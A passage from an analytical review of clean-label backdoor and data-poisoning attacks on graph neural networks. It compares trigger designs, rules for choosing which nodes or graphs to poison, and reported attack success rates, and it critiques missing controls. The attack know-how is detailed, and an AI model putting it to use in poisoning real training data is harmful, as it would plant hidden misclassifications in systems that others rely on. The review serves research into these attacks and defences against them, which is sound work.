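An attack posted online in December 2023 does meet the stricter definition. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, poison only labelled nodes of the target class and change neither labels nor links. They don't train the trigger. They take the largest feature values of the target-class training node with the most links and copy them into the same positions in the nodes they poison. At test time, the attacker copies the same values into the node under attack.

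They expected these features to work well as a trigger because the model already associates them with the target class. They also expected copied values to look natural and to keep neighbouring nodes similar. In the main experiments, the trigger covers 5% of the features, or about 72 of Cora's 1,433. If the chosen node has fewer non-zero features than that, random values from the same range fill the rest. Xing and colleagues describe the features of Cora and CiteSeer as sparse, so a large part of the trigger on those datasets is probably random.

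Choosing a well-connected source node made little difference. In a test with a smaller trigger on GraphSAGE, the ASR averaged over Cora's seven classes was about 69% with the best-connected node as the source and 73% with the least connected. The size of the copied values mattered far more. On Flickr, a network of images, triggers made from the smallest non-zero values had an ASR of zero for five of the seven classes.

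Xing and colleagues attacked each class in turn and also ran two variants of the attack. One poisons randomly chosen nodes and relabels them, and the other inserts the trigger values at random positions. The averages below are for ChebNet, a GNN, at a poisoning rate of 4%.

| Dataset | Labelled training nodes | ASR, correct labels | ASR, relabelled | ASR, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 87.8% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
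| CiteSeer | 120 | 98.9% | 99.5% | 51.0% |
| PubMed | 60 | 89.1% | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| Flickr | 44,625 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 35.6% |

This comparison of clean-label and label-flipping attacks is fairer than most because the trigger stays the same and only the choice and labelling of the poisoned nodes change. Keeping the labels correct lowered the attack success rate on Cora by 9 points with ChebNet and 15 with GraphSAGE. On CiteSeer and Flickr the drop was around one point, but both versions were so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger difference.

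ASR varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With GraphSAGE, one Cora class had an ASR of 47.6% with correct labels and 98.5% with relabelling. On Flickr, one class had an ASR of only 1.5% with a third model, ARMAConv, though relabelling achieved only 4.3% there. At a poisoning rate of 6%, clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points in nearly all cases.

All three models in these experiments give a node's own features separate weights, as GraphSAGE does. That favours a feature trigger, and Xing and colleagues did not test a GCN.

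They also compared their attack with UGBA, a label-flipping attack that attaches trained nodes, after restricting it to correctly labelled nodes. With ChebNet, this converted attack did slightly better than theirs on Cora, PubMed and Flickr but much worse on CiteSeer, at about 54%. Its victim models had a clean accuracy of around 87% on PubMed, compared with 76% for those of the Xing attack. This large gap suggests that the two attacks ran on different training splits, so small differences between their results mean little.

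### How much the copied features do by themselves

In the small datasets, a 4% poisoning rate means very few poisoned nodes, such as two or three of the 60 labelled nodes in PubMed. It would be surprising if a model learned an arbitrary pattern from so few examples and then followed it 89% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that the trigger consists of evidence for the target class. If a model has learned that certain words are typical of papers on diabetes, copying those words into another paper should move its prediction towards diabetes, with or without poisoning. The random-position variant supports this, since its ASR on Cora was 34.9%, down from 87.8%. The support is stronger if the random positions stayed the same in training and testing, because the model could then have learned that trigger as easily as the original. If the positions changed from node to node, the drop could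 also be due to the lack of a consistent pattern to learn. Xing and colleagues do not say which they used.

The results at different poisoning rates also fit this explanation for the small datasets. On Flickr, the ASR for most classes was low at poisoning rates below 2% and rose rapidly above that, so poisoning clearly mattered. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed the ASR rose more slowly, most slowly on PubMed. The ASR would rise slowly if the trigger already worked on a clean model. Xing and colleagues did not run the no-poison control that would have settled the question.

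Flickr's training set contains 44,625 nodes. If a poisoning rate of 4% refers to the whole training set, it would mean 1,785 poisoned nodes. The smallest class has only 1,742, so an attack on that class would poison every labelled example in it.

A high ASR for Flickr's largest class may be weak evidence that a trigger works. Triggers made from the smallest feature values failed in most classes but had an ASR of 82.8% in this one. The class makes up 42% of the training set, and the models are right less than half the time, so they probably assign many nodes to it whatever the trigger.

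### A single added node

At CIKM 2024, Fan and Dai presented *Effective Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, which describes an attack that adds a single node as the trigger without changing the features of existing nodes. According to Zhang and colleagues, who call the attack ECGBA, it combines a trained trigger generator with a surrogate GCN used to select which nodes to poison.

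A single node is easy to add and easy to overlook, but Zhang and colleagues say that its small size limits the attack. In their later rerun, the attack success rate ranged from 26% to 43%, depending on the dataset and model.

The Fan-Dai attack is relevant here mostly because of how it chooses nodes. Zhang and colleagues write that it poisons nodes which the surrogate has "misclassified as target classes". They more likely mean target-class nodes that the surrogate gets wrong than nodes of other classes, which is the literal reading. A trigger on nodes with other labels would teach the model to associate it with those labels. Zhang and colleagues also say their own method improves on the attack's measure of uncertainty, which fits the first reading.

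### Uncertain nodes and a trained feature trigger

The Xia attack, published in April 2025, returns to feature triggers but trains them and selects its nodes by model uncertainty. Xia, Zhao and colleagues named it CGBA in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*. Xing and colleagues had already used that name for a different attack, so this report identifies each by its first author.

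The attacker trains a two-layer GCN on clean data as a surrogate and ranks the target-class training nodes by

$$\mathrm{Score}(v) = -\big(p_t(v) + \beta \deg(v)\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class, $\deg(v)$ is the number of links and $\beta$ is 0.01. The nodes with the highest scores are those with a low probability and few links. Xia and colleagues expect the model to rely on the trigger when a node's other features don't clearly indicate its class. They prefer nodes with few links because changing them affects fewer clean nodes.

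At this value of $\beta$, the links have little effect on most nodes' scores. A Cora paper has four links on average, which lowers its score by 0.04, as much as a rise of four percentage points in the probability would. The term mainly excludes very well-connected nodes.

Next the attacker decides which features to change. GraphLIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributes to a GNN's prediction, scores the features of the poisoned nodes, and the attacker picks the top 5%. A small neural network then generates values for these features, the same for every node. Its training loss has three parts:

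- The main part rewards a high probability for the target class on nodes with the trigger and correct predictions on the other labelled nodes.
- Another part rewards similarity between a poisoned node and its neighbours, so that the node does not look like an outlier.
- The last part rewards similarity between the node's features before and after poisoning.

The similarity terms take the form $K - \mathrm{sim}$, where $K$ is a threshold. In the published formula, $K$ has no effect on training, because subtracting the similarity from 0.1 or from 0.5 gives the same gradients. But Xia and colleagues report that changing $K$ changes the ASR, so their code must differ from the formula.

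The experiments poison 2% of the training nodes on Cora and Citeseer and 1% on Pubmed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each model. GAE is a graph autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct a graph's links from its node vectors.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.89% | 98.33% | 100% | 93.89% |
| Citeseer | 98.89% | 96.67% | 100% | 98.33% |
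| Pubmed | 96.67% | 98.33% | 100% | 100% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.41 points, and in half the cases the poisoned model was slightly more accurate than the clean one. Every ASR in the table is a multiple of 1/180, even for Pubmed, where the triggered test set should contain nearly 2,000 nodes. Each ASR probably comes from about 180 trials, so one node changes it by more than half a point.

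These are the highest success rates of the four attacks, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Xia and colleagues train on 70% of each graph, which gives about 1,900 labelled nodes on Cora, compared with 140 in the experiments of Xing and colleagues. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attacker therefore poisons 38 nodes, nearly twice the number in the entire target class of the smaller training set.

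The Xia attack also did better than two label-flipping attacks with feature triggers, MIA and NFTA. On Pubmed with a GCN, its ASR was 96.67%, compared with 38.89% for MIA and 55.01% for NFTA. This doesn't show that keeping the correct labels leaves an attack just as effective, because MIA and NFTA used random trigger values on Pubmed, while the Xia attack used trained ones. The Xu-Picek attack, which Xia and colleagues adapted by putting random feature values into random nodes, had an ASR of 47.22% in the same setting. Some of that difference must again come from training the trigger, and some from choosing the nodes.

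### A trigger that makes hard nodes easy

The two steps of the Xia attack seem to work against each other. Poisoning uncertain nodes makes sense under the earlier loss calculation, because an example with probability 0.40 for its own class pushes the model's weights twelve times as hard as one with 0.95. But the attacker then trains the trigger to raise that probability. If the trigger raises a node from 0.40 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.60 to 0.05, at least in a model that responds to the features as the surrogate does. Turner and colleagues did the reverse, distorting images to make them harder to classify.

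Xia and colleagues argue that raising the probability creates a strong association between the trigger and the target class. In their method, however, a fixed surrogate already responds to the trigger before the victim trains on any poisoned node. Another model trained on almost the same data would probably respond similarly. If so, part of the ASR comes from an ordinary adversarial change, the same on every node, that would also work on a clean model.

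Poisoning does contribute to the attack's success to some extent. When Xia and colleagues raised the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed from 30 to 150, the attack success rate rose from an already high level. They give no result for zero poisoned nodes. Of the three attacks with feature triggers, only PerCBA has evidence that a clean model ignores the trigger.

### Random nodes or uncertain ones

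Xia and colleagues tested their selection method by replacing it with a random choice of target-class nodes. To make the difference easier to see, they used a third of the usual number of poisoned nodes, which would be about 13 on Cora and 46 on Pubmed. Their method did clearly better on all three datasets. They did not report this comparison at the full poisoning rate, where the advantage may well be smaller.

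The random version also drops the preference for nodes with few links, so the test can't show that uncertainty alone made the difference. Having few links could itself help the attack. In a GCN, a node's own features get about half the weight if it has one neighbour and about a tenth if it has nine, so a feature trigger is much stronger during training on a node with few links. Xia and colleagues give clean accuracy as their only reason for preferring such nodes.

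The other papers on feature triggers have no comparable test. Xing and colleagues poison target-class nodes in the order in which the training set lists them, though they cite research on images in which poisoning difficult examples worked better than poisoning random ones. Selection could hardly have helped much on the small datasets, where the class has only 20 labelled nodes and about six of them are poisoned. Yang and colleagues choose nodes for their lack of links and do not compare this with other selection methods.

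Zhang and colleagues tested selection more broadly by adding their selection rule to several existing attacks. The rule combines a low probability for the target class with uncertainty across all classes. Averaged over three models, the ASR of the Fan-Dai attack rose by 18 to 29 points on four datasets. On Cora, it rose from about 35% to 57%. The Xu-Picek attack, which uses a random trigger, gained less than 5 points on any dataset. One attack with trained triggers lost about 2 points on Cora, although they state that all the attacks improved.

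In their own attack, random selection lowered the ASR and made it vary more between runs, but removing the trigger's special training weakened the attack more. Together, these results suggest that choosing uncertain nodes helps a trigger that already works to some extent but does little for one that has little effect on the model.

### Whether hard examples are still clean-label

The term "clean-label" is doubtful for the nodes that are most useful to poison. Meguro and colleagues exclude any example that the attacker's model assigns to another class, because they regard poisoning it as label-flipping in effect. The Xia attack ranks nodes from lowest to highest probability for the target class, so any nodes in that class that the surrogate misclassifies tend to come first.

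The table estimates how often this happens from the size of the training sets and the accuracy of the clean GCN. It assumes that classes are equally large and that the surrogate errs as often on training nodes as on test nodes.

| Dataset | Nodes the attacker poisons | Target-class training nodes | GCN error rate | Estimated misclassified nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 38 | 271 | 13.6% | 37 |
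| Citeseer | 47 | 388 | 24.2% | 94 |
| Pubmed | 138 | 4,601 | 13.0% | 599 |

On these assumptions, misclassified nodes could make up nearly all of the poisoned nodes on Cora and all of them on the other two datasets. The real numbers are probably lower, since a model makes fewer errors on the nodes it has trained on. Xia and colleagues do not report how many of their poisoned nodes the surrogate misclassified. Still, the estimate shows that the rule of Meguro and colleagues could exclude a large share of the nodes this attack poisons.

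The way a model learns supports Meguro and colleagues' view, because the loss doesn't depend on whether a label is true. If a neural networks paper uses the words and citations typical of reinforcement learning, training on it with its correct label changes the model's weights in much the same way as training on a reinforcement learning paper relabelled as neural networks. In both cases, most of the lasting effect is on the weights for the trigger. A high ASR from such nodes is therefore weak evidence about whether correct labels protect a model.

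The argument for counting attacks that poison unusual nodes as clean-label is that they fit the definition by Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker can't change labels. An attacker can choose unusual nodes without access to the labels, and someone who checked each poisoned node by hand would find its label correct. A defender who excluded these nodes would be ignoring an attack that a real attacker could use.

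The attacker also can't create misclassified nodes at will, unlike an attacker who can change labels. On Cora, with 20 labelled papers in the target class, a model with 80% accuracy would misclassify only about four of them.

Misclassified nodes may not be the most effective ones to poison. Zhang and colleagues' selection rule gives extra weight to nodes for which the model spreads its probability over many classes. A confidently misclassified node doesn't get this extra weight. Their description of the Fan-Dai attack may mean that it poisons target-class nodes the surrogate misclassifies. If so, replacing those nodes with ones whose predicted class was uncertain raised the attack's ASR considerably. That would be surprising if hard examples helped only because they resemble relabelled ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the description is ambiguous and their adaptation may not have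 kept the attack's original selection method.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different questions. Allowing any target-class node to be poisoned shows what an attacker without access to the labels can achieve. Experiments on how much a model gains from correct labels need to exclude the misclassified nodes or at least report their number. An experiment could separate the effects of misclassification and uncertainty by using the same trigger to poison equal numbers of misclassified nodes and uncertain but correctly classified ones. Xia and colleagues compared their selection only with random nodes, so their results can't show which kind of node accounts for its advantage.

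The choice also affects how well correct labels hide an attack. A defender could train a model and look for nodes whose labels disagree with its predictions, which could flag misclassified nodes even if nobody had changed their labels. The Xia trigger may prevent this by making the poisoned nodes look more typical of their class, but that also makes them much easier to classify, and the attacker chose them because they were hard to classify.

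## Why triggers lose to a graph's own structure: studies of 2025

Choosing uncertain examples did little for the Xu-Picek trigger in node classification, which suggests that a random subgraph has a more basic weakness. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (September 2025), Yadong Wang and colleagues looked for that weakness. They returned to classifying whole graphs and kept the random subgraph as the trigger, changing only where it goes in a graph and which graphs receive it.

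In their account, the ordinary structure of a poisoned graph competes with the trigger because both predict the same label, and the ordinary structure has the advantage because it is far more common. If 10% of a training set with two equal classes carries the trigger, four in five target-class graphs don't have it, and the model can classify those only by learning their real structure. It can then classify most of the poisoned graphs the same way, so the trigger adds little. Turner and colleagues gave much the same reason for the failure on images. The account conflicts with Xu and Picek's suggestion that a GNN readily learns an extra pattern it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues later made a similar diagnosis for node classification, using scores for how much a trigger matters to a prediction.

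Yadong Wang and colleagues tested their account by varying the size of the trigger. They poisoned NCI1 at a rate of 10%, trained a GCN and varied the trigger from 10% to 50% of the average graph size, or from about 3 atoms to 15. The ASR rose with trigger size. They take this as support for their account, since a larger trigger is a stronger pattern and leaves less of the real structure intact.

However, a larger trigger also changes the test graphs more. With an edge probability of 0.8, a trigger of 3 atoms has two or three links, while one of 15 atoms has about 84. The average NCI1 compound has only 32. A change of that size might change the predictions of even a model trained only on clean data, and the experiment had no control to rule this out. Most of the other experiments used a trigger of five nodes, because very large triggers are easy to notice.

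### A method from video that backfired

If the real structure is too easy to learn, an attacker could try to weaken it before adding the trigger. Turner and colleagues had done this by distorting images, and Zhao, Ma and colleagues did it with videos in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020). Zhao's group added faint noise to target-class videos to make the content harder to recognise, then put the trigger in a corner of the frame. At test time they used only the trigger.

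Yadong Wang and colleagues adapted the method to graphs by flipping links. They chose the flips that most increased the model's loss for the graph's true label, and did not change the node features. They limited the number of flips to 10% of the average number of nodes, or about three in an NCI1 compound. They then inserted the random subgraph as usual.

The attack success rate fell well below the trigger-only rate when they left the flips out at test time. When they kept the flips in the test graphs, it recovered and slightly exceeded the trigger-only rate. They conclude that the model had learned the flips as part of the trigger, so a test graph without the flips contained only part of the pattern.

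The loss calculation suggests how this could happen. A graph that is hard to classify causes large updates to the model's weights, but those updates can strengthen any feature that could explain the label, including the flips. Noise in a video slightly changes a great many pixels, whereas three flips in a molecule with 32 bonds are large changes, and message passing carries their effects to the surrounding atoms. The trigger alone worked worse at test time, which is fairly good evidence that the model had learned to rely partly on the flips instead. If the flips had only hidden the real structure, the trigger should have worked better.

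The recovery is weaker evidence because the flips may have caused part of it without the trigger. In training, the flips make a target-class graph look less like the target class. If the same rule chose the flips at test time, they would make a graph from the other class look less like its own class. Since NCI1 has only two classes, this would push the graph towards the target class, perhaps even in a clean model. Testing the flipped graphs without the trigger would have shown how much the flips contributed. The Meguro attack also uses flips chosen by gradients, but its flips are the entire trigger, and the attacker always includes them at test time.

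The choice of trigger may also have mattered. Zhao and colleagues tested their noise with three kinds of trigger on two video datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The ASR of fixed and random patterns stayed below 5% with or without noise. With a pattern trained to make a clean model predict the target class, noise raised the ASR from 61.1% to 82.2% on UCF-101 and from 69.2% to 81.7% on HMDB-51. So on videos, weakening the real content helped only a trigger that already worked. The graph experiment used a random trigger, so the flips might have helped little even if they had caused no trouble. The experiment doesn't show that the method would also fail with a trained trigger on graphs.

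### Placing the trigger nodes far apart

Yadong Wang and colleagues then looked for a better place to put the trigger. Xu and Picek had picked the trigger's nodes at random. The new method spreads them across the graph so that the trigger affects many of the real substructures.

1. The attacker removes any nodes without links.
2. The attacker picks one of the nodes with the fewest links, which tend to lie at the edge of the graph.
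3. For every other node, the attacker finds the shortest-path distance to the nearest node already picked.
4. The attacker picks the node for which this distance is largest, and repeats the third step until there are enough nodes.
5. The attacker inserts the trigger's links among the picked nodes.

If $S$ is the set of nodes already picked and $d$ the shortest-path distance, the next node is

$$v_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{v \notin S}\; \min_{u \in S} d(v,u)$$

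This greedy search doesn't always find the most widely spread set. Finding that set would mean comparing every possible combination of nodes, which takes too long on large graphs.

A graph with nine nodes shows how the search works. Nodes 1 to 7 form a chain, and a side branch leads from node 4 to node 8 and on to node 9. The attacker starts at node 1, which has one link. The farthest node is 7, six steps away, so the attacker picks it next. The table gives the distances used to choose the third node.

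| Node | Steps to node 1 | Steps to node 7 | Steps to the nearer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Node 9 has the largest value in the last column, so the trigger goes on nodes 1, 7 and 9, the three ends of the graph. If the trigger is a triangle, it links all three to each other. Nodes 1 and 7, which were six steps apart, become neighbours, so the trigger nodes are far apart only in the original graph.

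These shortcuts spread the trigger's influence. In a model that takes a plain average over neighbours, the triangle changes the vectors of nodes 1, 7 and 9 in the first round of message passing. The change reaches nodes 2, 6 and 8 in the second round and the remaining three nodes in the third. A triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 would add only one link, between nodes 1 and 3, and would affect only six of the nine nodes after three rounds, the number used by the victim models in these experiments.

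Real compounds are larger, and five atoms picked at random are rarely bonded to one another. Random placement therefore adds almost as many new links as distant placement, seven or eight in either case. If distant placement works better, it is probably because of which atoms the new links connect.

### Choosing graphs the model forgets

Yadong Wang and colleagues also change how they choose which target-class graphs to poison. They train a GCN on clean data as a surrogate and try two selection methods. The first picks the graphs to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability for their own class, much as the Xia attack does with nodes. The second picks the graphs the surrogate most often forgets during training.

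Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of a forgetting event in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. A forgetting event occurs when a model classifies a training example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. If the results for one graph over six checks are right, wrong, right, right, wrong and right, the graph has two forgetting events.

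In Toneva and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, about 31% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. The images with the most events tended to have unusual features. The counts had an average correlation of 89% between runs, so they reflect the examples more than chance. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels, the images with wrong labels were among the most often forgotten. An attacker could therefore get mislabelled examples from a dataset that already contains labelling errors, without changing any labels.

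The two rankings place a graph that the surrogate never classifies correctly at opposite ends. The confidence ranking puts it near the top because the surrogate gives its own class a low probability. Toneva and colleagues also put such examples at the top, by treating them as forgotten infinitely often. But Yadong Wang and colleagues' formula counts only changes from right to wrong, so the graph would score zero and come last.

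The paper describes low-confidence graphs as ambiguous, but on a two-class dataset the surrogate may confidently assign the lowest-ranked ones to the wrong class. As with the Xia attack, many of the poisoned examples may therefore be ones that Meguro and colleagues' rule forbids. The GCN misclassifies about 30% of NCI1 test graphs. At the same error rate in training, it would misclassify about 490 of the roughly 1,640 target-class graphs, while the attacker poisons at most 330. The paper doesn't report the actual number.

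### Results on four datasets

The experiments cover NCI1, the similar collection NCI109, Mutagenicity (4,337 compounds) and ENZYMES (600 proteins in six classes). All use a GCN surrogate and a 10% poisoning rate, and each result is an average over ten runs. The table compares random placement in randomly chosen graphs with distant placement in graphs chosen by confidence or by forgetting. The last column gives the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, when graphs are chosen by confidence.

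| Dataset | Victim | ASR, all random | ASR, distant + confidence | ASR, distant + forgetting | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | GCN | 58.84% | 82.93% | 74.38% | 0.41 |
| NCI1 | GIN | 76.65% | 89.42% | 87.63% | −0.91 |
| NCI109 | GCN | 63.25% | 84.88% | 78.53% | −1.45 |
| NCI109 | GIN | 75.42% | 87.91% | 84.18% | 1.18 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 47.87% | 86.23% | 79.69% | 0.58 |
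| Mutagenicity | GIN | 67.50% | 89.17% | 84.05% | 0.73 |
| ENZYMES | GCN | 21.53% | 41.36% | 39.51% | 0.33 |
| ENZYMES | GIN | 36.18% | 64.67% | 53.17% | 2.78 |

The confidence version scored 12 to 38 points higher than the all-random attack. The largest accuracy drop was 2.78 points on ENZYMES, which is fewer than two of the 60 test proteins.

These rates probably include errors that a clean model would make anyway, since the definition of ASR doesn't exclude them. On NCI1, the clean GCN misclassifies 30% of test graphs. If its errors fall equally on both classes, the all-random attack adds about 29 points and the improved one about 53. On ENZYMES, the clean GCN classifies only 35% of graphs correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the five wrong classes, 13% of graphs would go to the target class without an attack, so the all-random attack adds very little.

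The all-random column also retests the Xu-Picek attack. Its ASR of 58.84% on NCI1 is close to the 57.59% that a different group reported in March 2025, at a poisoning rate of 3%. Both figures are well below the original result and roughly match the retest by Meguro and colleagues once the clean model's errors are added back.

GIN had a higher ASR than GCN in every row. Yadong Wang and colleagues attribute this to GIN's ability to distinguish fine structural details. A more concrete reason is that GCN averages over an atom's neighbours, while GIN sums over them. Most atoms in these compounds are carbon, and linking a carbon atom to more carbon atoms changes the sum but barely changes the average. A trigger made only of extra links is therefore hard for a GCN to detect.

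### Which change helped more

Yadong Wang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on NCI1.

| Placement | Choice of graphs | ASR, GCN | ASR, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 58.84% | 76.65% |
| Random | Low confidence | 71.52% | 82.33% |
| Random | Often forgotten | 70.46% | 81.27% |
| Distant | Random | 75.16% | 85.28% |
| Distant | Low confidence | 82.93% | 89.42% |
| Distant | Often forgotten | 81.77% | 87.65% |

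Distant placement helped somewhat more than choosing low-confidence graphs. The gains from the two changes overlap, although the paper describes a strong synergy. With the GCN, placement alone added 16.3 points and choosing low-confidence graphs alone added 12.7, a total of 29, while the combination added only 24.1. The overlap may be because both changes weaken the real structure's influence on the prediction.

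The GCN figure for distant placement with often-forgotten graphs is 81.77% here but 74.38% in the main results, though the setting seems to be the same. If the lower figure is correct, choosing often-forgotten graphs added nothing to distant placement.

They also compared distant placement with two alternatives, placing the trigger on the nodes that an explanation tool rates least important or on those with the fewest links. With graphs chosen by low confidence, the GCN's ASR was about 67.5% for both, four points below random placement. Spacing the nodes far apart therefore seems to matter more than choosing unimportant ones. But the attacker presumably inserts the trigger in the same way at test time, and shortcuts across a molecule may disturb a clean model more than a compact cluster does. Without a no-poison control, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better training of the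 backdoor.

Placement and selection mattered less in an attack with a trained trigger, which can adapt to each graph and so has less need of a favourable position. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean-label attack called DPSBA, in which small neural networks generate the links and features of a four-node trigger for each graph. DPSBA also poisons the graphs with the lowest confidence, but it replaces well-connected nodes that strongly affect the surrogate's prediction. Removing the graph selection step lowered the GCN's ASR by about 3 points on both datasets tested, a set of proteins and a set of compounds called AIDS. Removing the node selection step lowered it by 3.2 points on the proteins and 1.1 points on AIDS.

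### The same trigger with changed labels

Yadong Wang and colleagues reran their attack on NCI1 with relabelled graphs from the other class, which allows a direct comparison with label-flipping for the same kind of trigger.

| Victim | All random, correct labels | All random, relabelled | Distant + confidence, correct labels | Distant + confidence, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.84% | 66.3% | 82.93% | 86.7% |
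| GIN | 76.65% | 71.5% | 89.42% | 91.2% |

Correct labels weaken the attack less than the paper's account suggests. Compared with its relabelled version, the all-random attack did 7.5 points worse with the GCN but 5 points better with GIN. The improved attack lost at most 4 points. This may be partly because misclassified target-class graphs affect training much as relabelled ones do.

For relabelled graphs, the attack worked best on those the surrogate had classified most confidently before relabelling. Choosing the least confident ones lowered the ASR. The paper's explanation is that confidently classified graphs fit their new labels better. This is hard to follow, because a compound that clearly belongs to one class fits the other poorly. The loss calculation gives a simpler reason. With two classes, high confidence in a graph's old class means a low probability for the target class, so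 the graph has the largest effect on the model's weights once it is given the target label. In both versions of the attack, the best graphs to poison were those with the lowest probability for the target class.

### Rare patterns and common ones

A trigger also works better if it is rare in the clean data. Wang, Sun and colleagues reran several label-flipping attacks on the AIDS dataset with correct labels. Two of the attacks differ only in how common the trigger is. One uses the rarest motif (a small pattern of links) in the dataset, and the other uses the most common.

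| Trigger | ASR, relabelled | ASR, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most common motif | 56.08% | 1.80% |
| Random subgraph | 85.38% | 37.11% |
| Rarest motif | 92.69% | 84.37% |
| Trained for each graph | 93.21% | 91.88% |

The clean GCN classifies 98.64% of AIDS graphs correctly, so its errors can't inflate these rates much. The most common motif had almost no effect with correct labels. It already occurs in many clean graphs, presumably of both classes, and the model learns from those in the other class that the motif doesn't indicate the target class. The rarest motif has few such counterexamples, and its rate fell by only 8 points.

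A trigger needs to occur often in the poisoned graphs, but it helps if it occurs almost nowhere else. This qualifies the account of competing features, in which a trigger is weak partly because it's rare. A rare motif also makes a graph look unusual, which is a drawback for the attacker.

### A node type as the trigger

*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Sun and Dai, March 2025) presents SCLBA, an attack that uses rarity in a different way. Its trigger is a type of node that already occurs in the data, such as a particular chemical element. Sun and Dai call it a semantic backdoor because the trigger is a natural feature of the input. In a well-known example from images, a backdoored model classifies green cars as birds.

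The attacker first looks for the node type with the weakest connection to the non-target classes. The measure is degree centrality, the number of a node's links divided by the number of other nodes in its graph. The attacker adds up the centrality of all nodes of type $c$ in the non-target training graphs:

$$I(c) = \sum_{G} \;\sum_{v \in G,\ \text{type}(v)=c} \frac{\deg(v)}{n_G - 1}$$

Here $n_G$ is the number of nodes in graph $G$. The type with the lowest total becomes the trigger.

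This total mostly depends on how often a type occurs, though Sun and Dai describe it as a measure of importance. A type that occurs 1,000 times with a centrality of 0.04 has a total of 40, while one that occurs ten times with a centrality of 0.2 has a total of only 2. In BZR_MD, one of their datasets, the average graph has 21 nodes and 225 links, so nearly every pair of nodes has a link. Every node's centrality is then close to 1, and the score is in effect a count of occurrences.

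Next the attacker randomly picks target-class graphs and replaces one to three random nodes in each with nodes of the chosen type. The links and the label stay the same. In a molecule, this means swapping an atom for one of a different element. The attacker makes the same replacement in test graphs. The table shows the results for a GCN. The first two result columns are for one replaced node, and the last two are for a 3% poisoning rate, with three replaced nodes for SCLBA.

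| Dataset | SCLBA, 1% poisoned | SCLBA, 3% poisoned | SCLBA, three nodes | Random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 97.80% | 98.20% | 100% | 19.64% |
| NCI1 | 74.01% | 96.13% | 99.56% | 57.59% |
| Mutagenicity | 75.51% | 91.16% | 99.65% | 56.50% |
| BZR_MD | 71.61% | 86.45% | 99.68% | 42.16% |
| TWITTER | 98.69% | 98.92% | 99.98% | 58.12% |

Clean accuracy dropped by at most 0.65 points in these tests. On NCI1, a poisoning rate of 3% means about 99 compounds. The attacker replaces one atom in each, or about one in a thousand across the training set, and still reaches an ASR of 96%.

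Sun and Dai attribute the advantage over the random subgraph to node features, which the subgraph's links don't carry. The way a GCN handles node types supports this. If each type has its own feature, it also has its own first-layer weights, which affect the prediction only when that type is present. For a type that hardly occurs in clean graphs, these weights are trained almost entirely on the poisoned graphs, and few clean graphs provide counterexamples. This remains an inference, because Sun and Dai did not test other node types to see whether the rarest one works best.

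Some of the high rates need qualification. The TWITTER graphs represent words in tweets and have four nodes on average, so replacing three of them leaves little of the original graph. In BZR_MD, a poisoning rate of 1% means only two or three poisoned graphs, which are unlikely to account for an ASR of 71.61%. The clean model's errors probably contribute about 26 points, and the chosen type may already count as evidence for the target class if it occurs naturally there. Poisoning does have an effect, since the ASR rose to 93.55% at a poisoning rate of 7%, but the trigger was not tested on a clean model.

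### Activation by accident

A trigger that occurs in nature can activate the backdoor without an attacker. Sun and Dai say that the node type chosen as the trigger may exist in graphs of any class. Replacing one node was enough to send 96% of NCI1 test compounds to the target class, so a natural compound from the other class that contains a single atom of the trigger element might well be misclassified the same way. Semantic backdoors are meant to work like this, and an attacker could take advantage of it by choosing such a compound and leaving it unaltered.

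They did not measure how often accidental activation happens. The small accuracy drops show that it can't be common but don't rule it out. NCI1's test set has about 820 compounds, half of them from the non-target class. If 1% of that half contained the element naturally, that would be about four compounds, and misclassifying all four would lower accuracy by half a point at most. With a GCN, accuracy changes on NCI1 ranged from a gain of 0.39 points to a drop of 0.34. The drops were larger with GAT (1.05 points) and GraphSAGE (0.73). Accidental activation could account for part of such a drop, or random variation between training runs could hide its effect.

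The selection rule favours types that hardly occur in non-target graphs, so the backdoor rarely activates by accident. But the rarer the type, the less natural it is for dozens of poisoned compounds to contain it. An element common enough to go unnoticed would activate the backdoor by accident more often, and clean graphs in other classes that contain it would weaken the backdoor during training.

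## Label-flipping attacks rerun with correct labels, 2026

In the comparisons so far, attacks have lost between almost none and most of their success when the labels were kept correct. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this for node classification with three label-flipping attacks that use trained triggers (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA). They reran each attack so that it poisoned only labelled nodes of the target class and left the labels unchanged, and they mark the converted versions with the suffix "-C".

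### Three attacks with trained triggers

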